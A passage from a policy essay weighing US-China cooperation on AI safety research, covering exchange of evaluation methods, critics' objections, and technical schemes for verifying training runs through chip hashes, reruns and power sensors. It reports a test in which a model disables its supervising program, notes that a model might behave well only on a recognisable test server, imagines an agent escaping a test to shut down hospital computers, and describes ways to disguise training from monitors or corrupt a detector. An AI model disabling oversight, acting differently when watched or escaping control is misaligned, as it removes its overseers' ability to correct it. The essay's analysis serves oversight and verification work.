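| Singer | Advice on organising the testers | The prompts that drew out the behaviour |
| Guest and Williams | Technical details of the test | Counts that would reveal how capable the model is |
| RAND | A level of the behaviour that should cause concern | The test itself |
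| Center for American Progress | Published alignment and control findings, available to everyone | Other proprietary technology |
| Liu, as reported by 최 | A shared definition of dangerous autonomy | Core technology and the model's parameters |
| Xiao | The evaluation method, through a working group | No stated limit |

If the Chinese laboratory receives the description and the scoring rule, its engineers can rebuild the test on their own computers and check for themselves whether it works. They can train one small model to switch off its supervisor and another to leave it alone, then see whether the test distinguishes the two. If it does, they can use it on their own large model. They will have to do their own elicitation, so a low count would again be ambiguous.

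The engineers could also misuse the test by training their model on it until the count falls to zero, or by rewarding the model for disabling the supervisor. These two risks make developers wary of publishing such tests. Withholding the software would slow the engineers down, but they could easily copy the basic idea from a good description.

The Americans benefit most if the Chinese engineers share results in return. For example, the engineers might notice that their model recognises the artificial server and behaves well only there. If they reported this, the American laboratory would have reason to distrust its own low counts of bad behaviour. An exchange would not oblige them to report it, whereas members of a joint team would see the same runs. The exchange could also begin with results from Shanghai, and Sheehan expects that advances in testing may well come from China.

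### Claims that neither side can check

Sheehan says that the exchange does not require either government to trust the other to tell the truth. If Chinese officials said that they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans could not simply believe them. But after hours of detailed discussion, he argues, it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and put effort into safeguards. Each side would gain confidence in the other's understanding of the problem without having to trust its intentions.

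This is plausible for a conversation between specialists, who would find it hard to bluff for long about an experiment they have never run. It is less reassuring about what companies do after the meeting, because a well-informed delegation could describe excellent tests that no developer in its country uses. Sheehan also concedes that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action.

The example of the supervising program suggests that a receiving laboratory can check some kinds of information more easily than others. It can try out a test method, and it can usually check a warning about a software vulnerability by looking for the flaw. It cannot check a statement that the other country's unreleased model disabled its supervisor in only 4 runs, or that a company stopped training when the count rose. Exchange therefore works well for methods and warnings but badly for scores and promises. Governments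 that want to rely on scores and promises will need verification, and the argument for building tools together is strongest there.

Each government also has to know what its own companies have found. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other government. The same applies to test results, because a government can unknowingly send its rival inaccurate results if a company left something out.

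### Who would gain more

As with joint work, the United States might give more than it received. RAND and Sheehan both think the United States leads in technical safety research, but they say China has regulatory experience to offer in return. According to RAND, by January 2025 all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers had discussed without settling on a design. Sheehan adds that Chinese regulators have run mandatory registration and testing of models without dramatically slowing innovation.

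Even if both sides contributed, the exchange would be uneven because they would share different kinds of knowledge. Sheehan notes that China's early rules were mainly about controlling information online, so they may offer fewer lessons about models that help attackers or resist their operators. Chinese laboratories could use American test methods almost immediately, while Washington could use China's administrative experience only if it adopted similar rules.

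The Center for American Progress goes further, arguing that publishing alignment research could benefit the United States even if China published nothing. Chinese developers might use the findings to make their own models safer, and because many of those models are free to download, users elsewhere would benefit too. This argument is convincing for techniques that do little except make models safer, but much weaker for those that also make models more useful, since the United States would be giving away an advantage for nothing. The former officials whom Chow reported on describe a different benefit, which is what American negotiators learn about China during talks.

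Chinese writers worry that the imbalance would favor the United States. Cai says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment or technology-review rules that the United States defines alone. Before the September dialogue, the state broadcaster CCTV demanded, in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, that the United States first prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies and subject those companies to independent audits.

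Separate research addresses part of Cai's concern, because each country tests its own models and neither inspects the other's. The concern still applies when they try to agree on what a result means. In the example, somebody has to decide whether 4 runs out of 200 is acceptable. If American researchers wrote the test and have the most experience with it, they will probably have the most influence over that decision.

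## The case against sharing safety research

Joint work and exchange make sense only if each government gains more than it gives away, and critics in Washington and Beijing doubt that theirs would. Many American critics expect China to use the research against the United States, while many Chinese critics expect the United States to use cooperation to keep China behind. Several of these critics would still let officials talk, but they object to handing over research or signing agreements that nobody can enforce.

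### Methods that also make better products

The technical argument in Washington builds on RAND's point that many safety techniques also make models more capable. A company won't use an AI agent to pay its bills if the agent ignores its instructions once in every fifty payments. A training method that cut the failures to one in five thousand would make the agent safer, and it would also make companies willing to buy it. An army would value the same improvement in software that directs drones.

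In The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026), Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to distinguish from information important to AI development. For example, test results that list the tasks on which a model misbehaved also show its developers what to fix.

A method that makes a model follow its developers' rules works whatever the rules are. Engineers can teach a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes by training it on such requests paired with refusals. With different examples, the same procedure would teach it to refuse questions about a banned protest. Chan observes that Chinese policymakers worry about chatbots saying the "wrong" things about Taiwan, which suggests that they would be interested in using the method this way.

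Supporters of sharing can convincingly reply that China's censors do not need American help, since Chinese chatbots already avoid forbidden subjects. But shared research could help Chinese developers make their models more reliable, which developers everywhere are still trying to do.

Part of this dispute is about facts that researchers could check. A laboratory could train two copies of a model, one with a particular safety method and one without, and compare them on ordinary work such as programming. If the scores hardly differed, publishing the method would do little to help others build more capable models. The answer would vary by method, so nobody can settle this for safety research as a whole. It would be much harder to find out from abroad whether the Chinese military had adopted a method.

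### The value of a lead

Some Americans see the US lead in AI as a safety measure in itself. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, argued in a May 2026 memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush releases and spend less time on safety, and both governments might then hesitate to regulate. According to Domino Theory, Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls for the Biden administration, wants to pair a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". The United States could then write the rules it thinks best and push China to adopt them.

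Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA. Bessent has said that the lead makes talks possible. On 20 November, in a Reuters paraphrase carried by AsiaOne, he said that American laboratories needed to keep it as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was not discussing joint research, and ten days earlier he had said he expected the two countries to compare testing practices. He evidently thinks that the United States can protect its lead and still exchange some methods.

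Bessent's example also shows the limits of a lead, because attackers are using Chinese models even though the United States is ahead. A lead may help defenders find and fix security holes first, but it does not stop attackers from using those models.

A shared safety method might not affect the American lead much. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sheehan attributed the gap to money as well as chips, saying that investors valued OpenAI at close to $800 billion and the leading publicly traded Chinese companies at $20 billion. A critic could answer that a country short of chips gains the most from a clever method, because it cannot make up the difference with computing power. Researchers can estimate the lead by counting the months until a Chinese model matches an American one's scores, but they have no good way to tell how much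 of any change came from a published safety method.

### Theft and intelligence collection

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, make a sweeping case against cooperation in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024). Their main example is nuclear power. In 2006 China agreed to build its nuclear energy programme around a reactor from the American company Westinghouse. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical, design and personal data from the company, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They conclude that "cooperation should be earned, not assumed". They also blame COVID-19 on a Chinese laboratory that received American research money, a much weaker example because scientists still dispute the origin of the virus.

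Members of Congress from both parties share the fear of theft. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said he saw a "likelihood" that the AI dialogue "would involve intellectual property theft", quoted in Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that China would buy what it could and "steal what they cannot", according to Lucy Quaggin in the South China Morning Post.

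In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers, which copies some of its abilities without access to its internals. Moolenaar welcomed the accusation in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). The Los Angeles Times pointed out that the White House did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns.

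Anyone who distils a model needs only to be able to use it, so a ban on joint research would not stop them. The White House said that copying a model this way strips out its security protocols. If Chinese developers have already copied the abilities of American models, Americans might be safer if those developers had the safeguards too.

The theft from Westinghouse is a better argument against joint projects, because it happened during a partnership. A joint laboratory would give each country's intelligence services more people to recruit. But it matters how the thief got in each time, because refusing to work together would protect little if most thieves broke into networks or copied products on sale.

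### What went wrong at Geneva

De la Bruyère and Picarsic also predicted, in March 2024, that Beijing would trade "its purported cooperation on AI safety" for easier access to American technology. Some accounts of the Geneva dialogue, held seven weeks later, fit the prediction.

Four unnamed people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The Economist's *MAD problem*, citing people familiar with the talks, says that the Chinese refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips.

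China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only the complaint about American restrictions, not the dismissal or the refusal. It said that Beijing had "expressed a stern stance" on the restrictions, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

Other accounts put more of the blame on preparation. Singer says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted to lift export controls. The free-market R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* likewise describes the Chinese representatives as non-technical officials from the Foreign Ministry. But the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists six Chinese bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates chatbots. They may still have sent officials rather than engineers.

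Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He thought the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. His account and Singer's suggest that better preparation could have produced a better meeting, whereas a deliberate refusal to discuss safety would be much harder to fix.

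It is also unclear whether the Chinese officials believed what they reportedly said. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks they did regard runaway AI as abstract. He told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister accepted the need for cooperation, but with a level of urgency "considerably lower than ours". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts Chinese claims to be ignorant of the risks. Notes from either delegation might show what was said, but probably not whether the speakers meant it.

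These accounts describe Chinese officials in 2024. In September 2026, China's spy chief warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official said the warning reflected private thinking inside Xi's government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

Such statements do not persuade sceptics. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden official, told The Economist that China expresses concern about AI safety "to make the Americans look bad". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) recommends comparing Chinese promises with what developers do. Anyone can make that comparison by reading the companies' safety documents and testing the models they release. The documents for DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, omitted safeguards common in American laboratories, according to *MAD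 problem*.

### Agreements that fail

Experience with other agreements makes former negotiators cautious even about sincere talks. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now studies AI safety, collected examples before the September summit. China suspended climate talks and several military dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015 both governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking with the "intent" of helping their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent.

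Kimmel also asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six experts from unofficial AI dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The experts from the unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample is small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the ratings suggest that people who have negotiated with Beijing on behalf of a government expect less progress.

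He accepts many of the critics' complaints but does not conclude that cooperation is hopeless. He would start with the dangers that threaten both countries. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, made a similar point in November. He said China's rulers were as unwilling as Americans to see rogue agents break into their computers and water utilities (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

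*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and keeping chip controls off the agenda, to prevent a repeat of the Geneva talks. It also calls for each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts.

The R Street Institute accepts talks between officials but opposes signing any agreement, because AI has no measure comparable to the tonnage that governments counted when they limited their navies. Senior American officials also doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times. These objections are a good reason not to sign a treaty now, but they are weak grounds for avoiding research on verification, which is meant to develop the missing measures.

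### Objections from Beijing

Chinese critics suspect that safety proposals are a covert way to hold China back. Sullivan says that Beijing naturally sees any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". An essay in September by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the suspicion some support. It called for cooperation with China to slow AI development and also for keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", as quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

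Amodei proposed slowing development, which joint research on verification or test design would not do by itself. Chinese officials can read a proposal to see whether it limits only China, but they cannot check the intentions behind it. McGuire's plan to widen the American lead and then press China to adopt American rules is close to what they fear. Some Chinese figures favour cooperation anyway. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.

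A related complaint is that cooperation cannot be equal while the United States restricts China's access to chips. Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. Chinese officials remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century, and are wary of deals that could lock the country into second place. Kimmel sees a parallel in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity before it negotiates limits.

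Unequal access to chips would affect joint research. On 20 November Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres that week. A joint team testing a verification tool on the newest American chips would probably have to use machines that Americans controlled.

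Outside experts disagree about US controls on chip exports to China. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Paul Triolo thinks tightening them makes technical dialogue harder. Singer would reject any trade of chips for safety. He can point out that Shanghai AI Lab ran its risk tests while the controls were in force, so Chinese researchers can contribute to safety research without the best chips.

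Some in China also fear that openness would expose weaknesses. *MAD problem* reports that they suspect requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese technology. The Economist reports this fear second-hand and names no one who holds it, but Chow reports that former US officials hope talks would reveal Chinese vulnerabilities, which gives the fear some basis. If a Chinese laboratory reported that its model was easy to trick, American intelligence agencies could exploit the flaw and politicians could cite it as a reason to ban the model.

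This fear is weaker for models that anyone can download, because Americans can already test those without permission. It is more serious for unreleased models and for data centres, where an inspection might reveal how many advanced chips China has. An American company would have similar worries about a Chinese inspector.

### Where the three positions part

The supporters of joint research, the supporters of exchange and the people who would share nothing give different answers to the same few questions.

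| Question | Research together | Research separately and exchange results | Share nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would a safety method help a rival build better or more obedient models? | Little, for a short list of topics | Little for most test methods, more for training methods | Too much, and nobody can draw a safe line |
| How much is a short lead worth? | Less than a safer rival | Enough to withhold techniques that mainly add ability | More than the rival would offer in return |
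| Does the other government take the dangers seriously? | Enough to work on those that both countries fear | Detailed talks will show how seriously | Its statements serve other aims |
| Would contact give away more than it taught? | Not if the work is open and limited | Not if each side vets what it sends | Yes |
| Must both countries build a tool before both will trust it? | Yes, for some verification equipment | Not for a test that the other side can rebuild | A shared tool cannot replace good conduct |

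Researchers could run experiments to measure how much a safety method improves a model, and use court records and company reports to learn how past thieves got in. A trial with a few engineers from each country could test whether building a tool together makes their governments more willing to rely on it. But estimating the value of a short lead requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve, so people who agreed on everything else could still disagree about whether to publish a method.

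## What research on verification and shared protocols would reveal

People who want joint research usually start with verification and shared protocols, because they expect work on them to give little away. Bucknall and colleagues make the most systematic case for this. They look for four risks in any area of safety research that rivals might share:

- The work could make AI systems more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
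- It could help the rival in particular, for example by showing a country that is behind how to catch up.
- It could expose secrets. A joint study of AI cyberattacks might require each country to describe the networks it wants to protect.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, by planting a flaw in shared software or misusing shared computers.

Their ratings for three of the areas they studied were as follows.

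| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Gains for the rival in particular | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Exposed secrets | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Moderate |
| Chance to do harm | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Moderate |

They gave evaluations the same ratings as infrastructure, except for a slightly lower one on the chance to do harm.

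Verification research carries little risk because it confirms claims already made. Nobody learns to train a better model from a tool that checks how much computing a company used. Bucknall and colleagues mention one exception, mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, which could uncover abilities that its developers did not know about. Protocols carry even less risk because they mostly write down common knowledge. Infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous models, and because a country may have to describe its existing systems before anyone can connect to them.

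These ratings are expert judgement, and Bucknall and colleagues did not measure the risks or define the line between "minimal" and "moderate". Their single rating for verification also covers very different work, from detecting a watermark in an AI-generated picture to attaching a device to a rival's chips. Following one claim through a check shows more clearly what a rival would learn.

### How an inspector could check a training run

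Suppose a company tells a foreign inspector that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, using about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The inspector can start with the arithmetic. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, credits Nvidia's H100 chip with 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so suppose the company used 40 percent of that capacity. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, which gives:

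10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

The claim adds up, but the company supplied most of the numbers. Shavit designed a way to test them without showing the inspector the model:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory and keep a register of their owners. Shavit thought this practical because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make such chips in 2023.
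2. During training, software built into each chip copies part of the model from the chip's memory at random moments and stores a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the copy changes, and nobody can work backwards from it to the copy.
3. The company keeps a transcript of the run, with its settings, its data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved along the way. It gives the inspector hashes of the transcript, so it cannot secretly change the record later.
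4. The inspector picks chips at random from the register, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and collects the stored hashes.
5. The inspector picks segments of the run at random, each starting at one checkpoint and ending at the next. The company loads the real files onto a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Programs there confirm that the files match the hashes, repeat the training and compare the result with the company's next checkpoint.
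6. Other programs on the trusted cluster check whether the run obeyed the agreed rules, such as a limit on operations.

The inspector can check the run by repeating a random sample of it. Suppose the company divided the run into 10,000 segments and falsified 5 percent of them. Each random pick has a 95 percent chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance that 60 picks all do is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. The inspector would therefore catch the company about 95 percent of the time by repeating 0.6 percent of its work. A trusted cluster of 100 chips, working as efficiently as the original 10,000, would need about 18 days to repeat those 60 segments.

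Smaller lies are much harder to catch. If the company falsified 1 percent of the segments, 60 picks would catch it only 45 percent of the time, and the inspector would need about 300 picks to reach 95 percent. If it falsified a single segment, 60 picks would almost certainly miss it. This is a serious gap because a developer can plant a backdoor in a model with only a few pieces of training data, as *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out. Sampling is therefore a good way to check how large a run was, but it can easily miss a small, harmful addition.

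The calculation also assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. Shavit warned that researchers had already fooled an early version of this check with fake transcripts, and that a determined cheat might use more computing on a fake than on the original run. If rerunning a false segment exposed it only half the time, the chance of catching the 5 percent falsification would drop from 95 to 78 percent.

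Reruns of declared work cannot reveal a run the company left out of its transcripts. In the example, the unused 60 percent of the chips' capacity would be enough for an undeclared run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The hashes on the chips should expose it, since the company would have to account for each one. But many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Shavit also accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat these features, although an inspector may find the damage afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes adding devices outside the chips, such as power sensors and taps on the network cables. It also proposes using interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

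### What the inspector would learn

| Step | What the inspector learns | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns how many chips, and of what type | What the owners use them for |
| Hashes stored on the chips | Possibly some of the company's code | The model itself |
| Chip inspection | Installed hardware and site security | The site, if the owner sends the chips to a neutral place |
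| Reruns on the trusted cluster | Whether the results match and the run obeyed the rules | The model, data and settings, if the cluster is secure |
| Power or current sensors | When the chips are busy, and with what kind of work | The raw recording, if a sealed device reports only alarms |

Chip numbers, which China has reason to keep secret, are the hardest to hide, because the inspector cannot take a fair sample without them.

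Source code is less of an obstacle. The software that copies the model has to find it in the chip's memory, and its location varies between training programs. An inspector might therefore need to examine the company's program to confirm that the software copied the right data. Shavit expects that companies may refuse to hand over their source code, and suggests having the trusted cluster check it instead.

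An inspector's sensors could also be used for spying. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that researchers have used physical signals from computers to recover the design and parameters of neural networks, and even to reconstruct users' text. One remedy is to make the recordings coarser. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings per second. Governments could agree on a maximum resolution, as the Open Skies countries did for their aircraft's sensors, but researchers would first have to measure how much a coarse recording still reveals.

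Most of these disclosures would come from inspections, so joint research could avoid them. Engineers from both countries could build the whole system around a public model on rented chips, then try to break the system. Security features inside chips are an exception, because designing them may require detailed knowledge of existing hardware. Bucknall and colleagues note that some proposed devices would work with any chip, which would partly avoid this problem.

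### What tests have found

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the small differences between chips' results by forcing every machine to add numbers in the same order and round them the same way. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters using this method, and anyone can repeat any step of the training on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get an identical result. Inspectors using the method would not have to decide how large a difference to permit. The method makes the calculations slower, however, and Gensyn published all the data and code, which a leading developer would not do.

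*Hawkeye* (2026) describes a way to reproduce an Nvidia chip's results exactly on ordinary processors without changing the original program. The method succeeded in every test on large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training. It could help Chinese inspectors, who cannot freely buy the newest American chips, but rerunning long segments of training this way would probably be very slow.

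There is also good evidence that external sensors can detect training, at least on one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their detector distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. When they disguised training in four ways, the detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time with no prior examples of them. The fourth hid small updates among ordinary requests, and the detector caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent.

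In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector on recordings of an operator's declared work and had it flag anything different, so he did not need to predict how hidden training might be disguised. On one H200, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The model was tiny by current standards, and Kimpson did not test an operator who studied the detector and adapted to it.

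Measuring how much hidden work took place is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran experiments on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). These chips use different amounts of energy per operation depending on the data and the number format, so an operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the savings for something else. They found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity from a power meter. When they assumed that inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the most an operator could hide fell to 5.9 percent. If the same figures applied to the 10,000 chips in the example, the meter alone would leave room for another run as large as the declared one, and the strictest checks would leave room for about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

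For whole data centres, the evidence comes from simulations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rise and fall in power as thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. They detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, this disguise increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent.

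Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but gives only a schematic design. Baker and colleagues expect operators will be able to get around both chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as ready to use, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could look for runs of 10²⁵ operations worldwide, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. He assumed that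 there were 10 million chips in the world and that all of them were in the register.

If the US and China wanted to check each other now, they would have to rely mainly on site visits, which reveal a great deal about their data centres. Better tools would let them check each other while revealing less, which is a good reason to do the research before anyone negotiates an agreement.

### Flaws hidden in a shared tool

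A partner who wanted to cheat later could plant a flaw in a jointly built tool, and Kimpson's experiments suggest the flaw could be very small. His detector raises an alarm when the current differs too much from that of the declared work. He set the threshold using 340 five-second recordings of that work. When he added 18 recordings of training, a minute and a half in total, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. It raised no more false alarms than before, so the inspector would have seen nothing wrong.

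An inspector who tested the detector by running an obvious training job would have been falsely reassured, because the corrupted detector still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training. An engineer reading the software would not have found the flaw either, because it was in the recordings.

Kimpson's result implies that the open development that Bucknall and colleagues recommend would have to cover the recordings and settings as well as the code, and that both sides would have to supervise the recording sessions. Shavit suggests that chip designers use open designs for security components so that inspectors can look for backdoors. A published design helps only if the finished chip matches it, and Baker and colleagues list checking for that match among the unsolved problems.

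Open research on verification could also help evaders, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns. Shavit proposes that inspectors keep some of their checks secret, as the IAEA does. The governments could combine openness with secrecy by publishing the shared tool and each adding private checks. However, a company would be reluctant to let a secret program read its model, so the private checks would have to use information the company had already agreed to release.

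### What shared protocols would reveal

Writing a protocol requires no access to anyone's models or data centres, which largely explains the minimal ratings. Following one can reveal much more. For example, a completed incident form might describe what an unreleased model can do.

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh propose a definition of an AI incident that the two countries could use: a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude clearly hostile acts by a state and gradual problems, such as a model slowly becoming less accurate. When they wrote, after Trump's May visit to Beijing, the two governments had no shared definitions. They recommend building on existing templates, including one from the Organisation for Economic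 Co-operation and Development (OECD).

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down hospital computers in several countries. This clearly fits the definition. A report would help Chinese hospitals defend themselves but also show Beijing what American agents can do. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and make reporting voluntary, so Washington could leave out details or stay silent. That protects secrets but makes the channel less reliable.

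The two governments could cheaply test the definition of a reportable incident by giving officials in each country the same 50 invented incidents and comparing which ones they would report. Neither side would have to disclose real incidents, and any disagreements would show where the wording needed work.

In safety frameworks, developers explain how they will identify and respond to dangerous abilities in their models. Several Western companies have published theirs, and Chinese developers have signed a set of safety commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Comparing these public documents would reveal almost nothing sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues suggest going further and agreeing on when a model poses an unacceptable risk. The sensitive information there would be each government's evidence for choosing a threshold, especially for biological weapons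 or cyberattacks.

Standards for protecting a model's weights, or parameters, are more delicate. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on encryption for very large models and on ways for outsiders to check a company's security without seeing the weights. They point out that countries already agree on international encryption standards while keeping their own implementations private. But engineers might reveal holes in their existing defences during the discussions. A good standard would also make each country's models harder for the other's spies to steal, so both governments would have to value protecting their own models more than stealing the other's.

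Countries can also use standards to their own advantage. Members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to use international technical standards rather than domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. Bucknall and colleagues say this rule gives Chinese actors cover to impose standards on foreign companies in China that they themselves largely pushed through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception.

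An AI standard could be similarly unfair if it required a security feature found only in the newest American chips, because Chinese developers would be unable to comply while export controls kept those chips from them. A standard that specified a result, such as detecting any attempt to copy a model's weights within an hour, would be fairer because each company could choose its own equipment. Someone would still have to verify that the equipment achieved the result.

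### A trial of safe sharing

A joint team could replace some of the expert judgement with measurements, much as American and Soviet scientists tried out methods of monitoring nuclear tests. The team would train a small model for the purpose, keep its details secret and build the checking system around it.

One group of researchers would receive everything an inspector would see, including the sensor recordings, and try to work out the model's design, data and settings. A second group would try the same using only public information. If the two groups did equally well, the checks would have leaked little. Another group would plant flaws in the tool, and outsiders would compete for rewards to find them. The share they missed would indicate how far open development can be trusted. Operators would also try to hide training runs and adapt after every failure, which Kimpson did not test.

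If the spying group reconstructed much of the model, the two countries should confine joint work to software and written protocols until somebody fixed the leak. If it learned almost nothing and the outsiders found nearly every flaw, the case for starting with verification would be strong. Intelligence agencies might still succeed where academics failed, so each government would probably want its own experts to attack the system in private before allowing an inspector near a real data centre.

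## How far research on evaluation and interpretability would help a rival

A verification tool checks something a developer has already declared. Evaluation and interpretability can uncover things the developer did not know, such as an unnoticed skill or a quirk in how a model processes text, and anyone who builds models might profit from such a discovery. RAND gave three examples in January 2025 when it argued for keeping technical work out of any engagement with China:

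- Training on human ratings is directly dual-use. Raters can reward answers that respect freedom and equality, or answers that follow Communist Party ideology.
- A test of skill at cyberattacks can be repurposed. Developers who can measure the skill can also train a model to improve at it.
- Interpretability can inspire better designs. RAND says that discoveries in the field have, in a few cases, led to new building blocks that made AI systems more efficient but no safer. Developers who are short of chips would benefit most.

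RAND also warns that a shared safety method could lead a rival to take more risks even if it never raises a test score, just as someone with better seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. A more controllable model is easier to put in charge of a power grid or a weapon, where its remaining faults could do more damage. American officials refused to share nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them.

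The human ratings example involves a method that is already public. The other two examples involve future work, and how much they should worry a government depends on which part of that work it would share.

### The parts of an evaluation

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, is a convenient example because both American and Chinese testers have used it. It uses 41 real security flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for that flaw, and tries to build an attack. It can earn up to 16 flags per flaw, for results ranging from crashing the program to running any code it chooses. To use the test, a laboratory needs the questions, software to run them, a way to get the model to do its best, and statistics to interpret the score.

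The statistics are the safest part to share. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

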